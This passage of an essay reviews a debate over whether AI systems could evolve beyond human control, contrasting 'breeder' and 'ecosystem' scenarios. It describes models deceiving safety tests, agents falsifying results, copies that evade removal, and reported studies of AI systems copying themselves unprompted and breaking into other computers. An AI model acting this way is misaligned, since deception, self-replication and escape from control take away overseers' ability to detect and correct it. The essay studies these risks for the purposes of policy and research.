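Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less dangerous than the ecosystem scenario, but not safe. Farmers have selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around their controls. As the breeding succeeded, people would gradually lose the advantage that keeps them in charge.

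Boudry replied in a July 2026 letter in PNAS, a shorter version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He argues that greater ability doesn't by itself produce a desire to dominate. Chess programs, for example, have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example supports his point about desire, but it is little evidence about control of systems with wider abilities. A chess program only chooses moves on a board, so playing better gives it no new way to affect anything else, whereas an AI agent that writes programs and uses the internet gains such ways as it improves.

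In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that people can judge complex AI systems only by their *phenotype*, meaning how they behave in tests. Such tests can miss rare but disastrous failures. If a failure happens once in a million uses, 10,000 tests will probably not reveal it, but a system that handles 100 million requests a day would fail this way about 100 times daily.

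Boudry acknowledges this risk in *What Does AI Want?*, but notes that breeders have nearly always worked like this. For thousands of years they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. The comparison is less reassuring if selection can favour individuals that merely do well in the test. Ofria decided which of his digital organisms could survive, so by Boudry's standard they were largely domesticated, yet they still evolved ways to get around his test. But Ofria noticed the problem and eventually fixed it, as Boudry expects AI companies to do.

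#### Is deception a sign of selfishness?

The two sides also disagree about what deceptive behaviour in language models means. Müller and colleagues see it as evidence that people can't reliably tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models mostly continue the kind of story they are given. In a scenario about a rogue AI, a model writes what a rogue AI might say, just as it declares love in a romance. He also argues that deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who found that newer models do better on tests of *alignment*, which measure whether models do what people want.

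Boudry and Friederich also object to the argument that a selfish AI would hide its selfishness to survive selection. The argument assumes that the AI is already selfish, so it can't explain how selection made it so.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't rule out the danger. Training could produce deceptive behaviour for some other reason, and selection could then preserve it because the tests fail to detect it. In their reply, Müller and colleagues similarly say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Better scores on alignment tests would then be weak evidence of alignment, since a deceptive model might also score well.

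### Who counts as a breeder?

Müller and colleagues think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry rightly objects that people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents become parents. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. However, agents can still influence selection under rules that people have set by falsifying their results.

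Open-weight models are a harder case because no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can download one, change it and publish the result. One user may want a model that attracts attention, another may want one that evades filters, and a criminal may want one that attacks computers. Müller and colleagues therefore compare this market to an ecosystem. Even if the original company selects for obedience, later users can select for something else.

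Boudry compares the development of AI to the breeding of dogs and crops. Thousands of people bred them without a common plan, and because they wanted different things, they produced many breeds. He expects varied demands on AI to make a single selfish type less likely. He attributes the harm done by a model bred for fraud to human intentions, as with a tobacco company that makes its cigarettes more addictive.

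Part of this disagreement is about words, since both sides accept that such models could do harm. But the distinction affects what would help. The police can look for a criminal who breeds a harmful model, but if a model spreads because it is good at spreading, arresting one user will not stop it, and people have to interrupt the copying.

### Why imperfect control can select for escape

Suppose there are a million copies of an AI program on the internet, and 100 of them have an inherited difference that makes them hard to detect. In each round, a security program removes 90% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the hidden ones, and every survivor then makes one new copy.

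| Round | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 39,996 | 324 | 40,320 |
| 5 | 320 | 1,890 | 2,210 |
| 10 | Almost none | 35,700 | 35,700 |
| 16 | Almost none | 1,214,000 | 1,214,000 |

For five rounds the security program seems to be working. By round 16 there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all of them can evade the program. Antibiotics have the same effect on bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, says that people must therefore keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

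Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, but doubts it would be catastrophic. In the example, defenders who noticed the hidden copies in round 5 could write a new program to detect them. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed like this for decades, and neither side has won permanently. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that people would have obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones.

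This is a reasonable argument against certain doom, but its analogies have limits. Most computer viruses don't evolve, because their copies don't vary. People therefore have little experience with software that does evolve. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, although he considers this an exception. Müller and colleagues cite cyanobacteria, microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The microbes did this without intelligence and without competing directly with each organism they harmed. Feral programs could also do lasting damage without threatening human survival, for example by taking up computing power that hospitals need.

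### How close is the danger?

The Brighter Side of News reports several caveats from the April paper: known agents could not fully replicate themselves, people still maintained the systems those agents ran on, and self-improvement experiments mostly took place in closed environments.

In July, Müller and colleagues cited newer evidence that the threat was near. In one study, AI systems had copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In another, language models had broken into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that this behaviour didn't result from evolution, but said it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

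The experiments show that copying is no longer the main obstacle for software. But exact copies of a program, like Cornell's cubes, have no inherited differences for selection to act on. A stronger demonstration would show copies that change, pass on their changes and keep spreading while people try to remove them.

Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should act without waiting for such a demonstration. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. When some experts think society could collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

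Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, because people lose the benefits of whatever they prohibit. For example, he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that risks of irreversible catastrophe may justify an exception, but doubts that AI expertise is enough to judge whether a machine would develop selfish goals, which he thinks also requires knowledge of psychology and biology. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, however, so this objection doesn't fully answer their warning.

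### What would test the premises?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess whether an AI system can become a lineage, not only how capable it is. They would check five properties:

1. It can create new instances of itself.
2. Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
3. It has a way to vary, for example by rewriting its own code.
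4. Something selects among the versions, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal.
5. It has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, and would forbid these agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They don't specify how much of each property is too much, so researchers would still have to measure what happens when the properties occur together. Experiments could help test the main factual premises in the dispute.

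| Premise | Possible test |
|---|---|
| AI systems can keep reproducing without people | In an isolated network, count how many working copies each copy makes before defenders remove it |
| Copies inherit useful changes | After many rounds, check whether later copies spread faster than the originals under the same conditions |
| Selecting for ability weakens control | Breed some groups of agents for ability and others at random, then compare how reliably they obey a stop command in tests that played no part in selection |
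| Open markets favour traits that nobody chose | Track which open-weight models people copy and modify most, and whether those models disobey instructions more often |

In the first test, each copy must make more than one working copy, on average, before its removal for the line to keep growing. At an average of 1.1, one copy becomes about 14,000 after 100 rounds, while at 0.9 the line almost certainly dies out. The same count would work for robots if it included only those that could themselves reproduce with the parts available.

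A result from a closed network might not hold on the internet, where there are more computers to occupy but also more defenders. Researchers would also have to keep the programs from escaping the test.

People can't settle by experiment whether to call a market of thousands of users "domestication", or how much benefit to give up to avoid a small chance of disaster. But they can take some precautions without settling either question. Müller and colleagues want human approval before an AI system can replicate or deploy itself, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.
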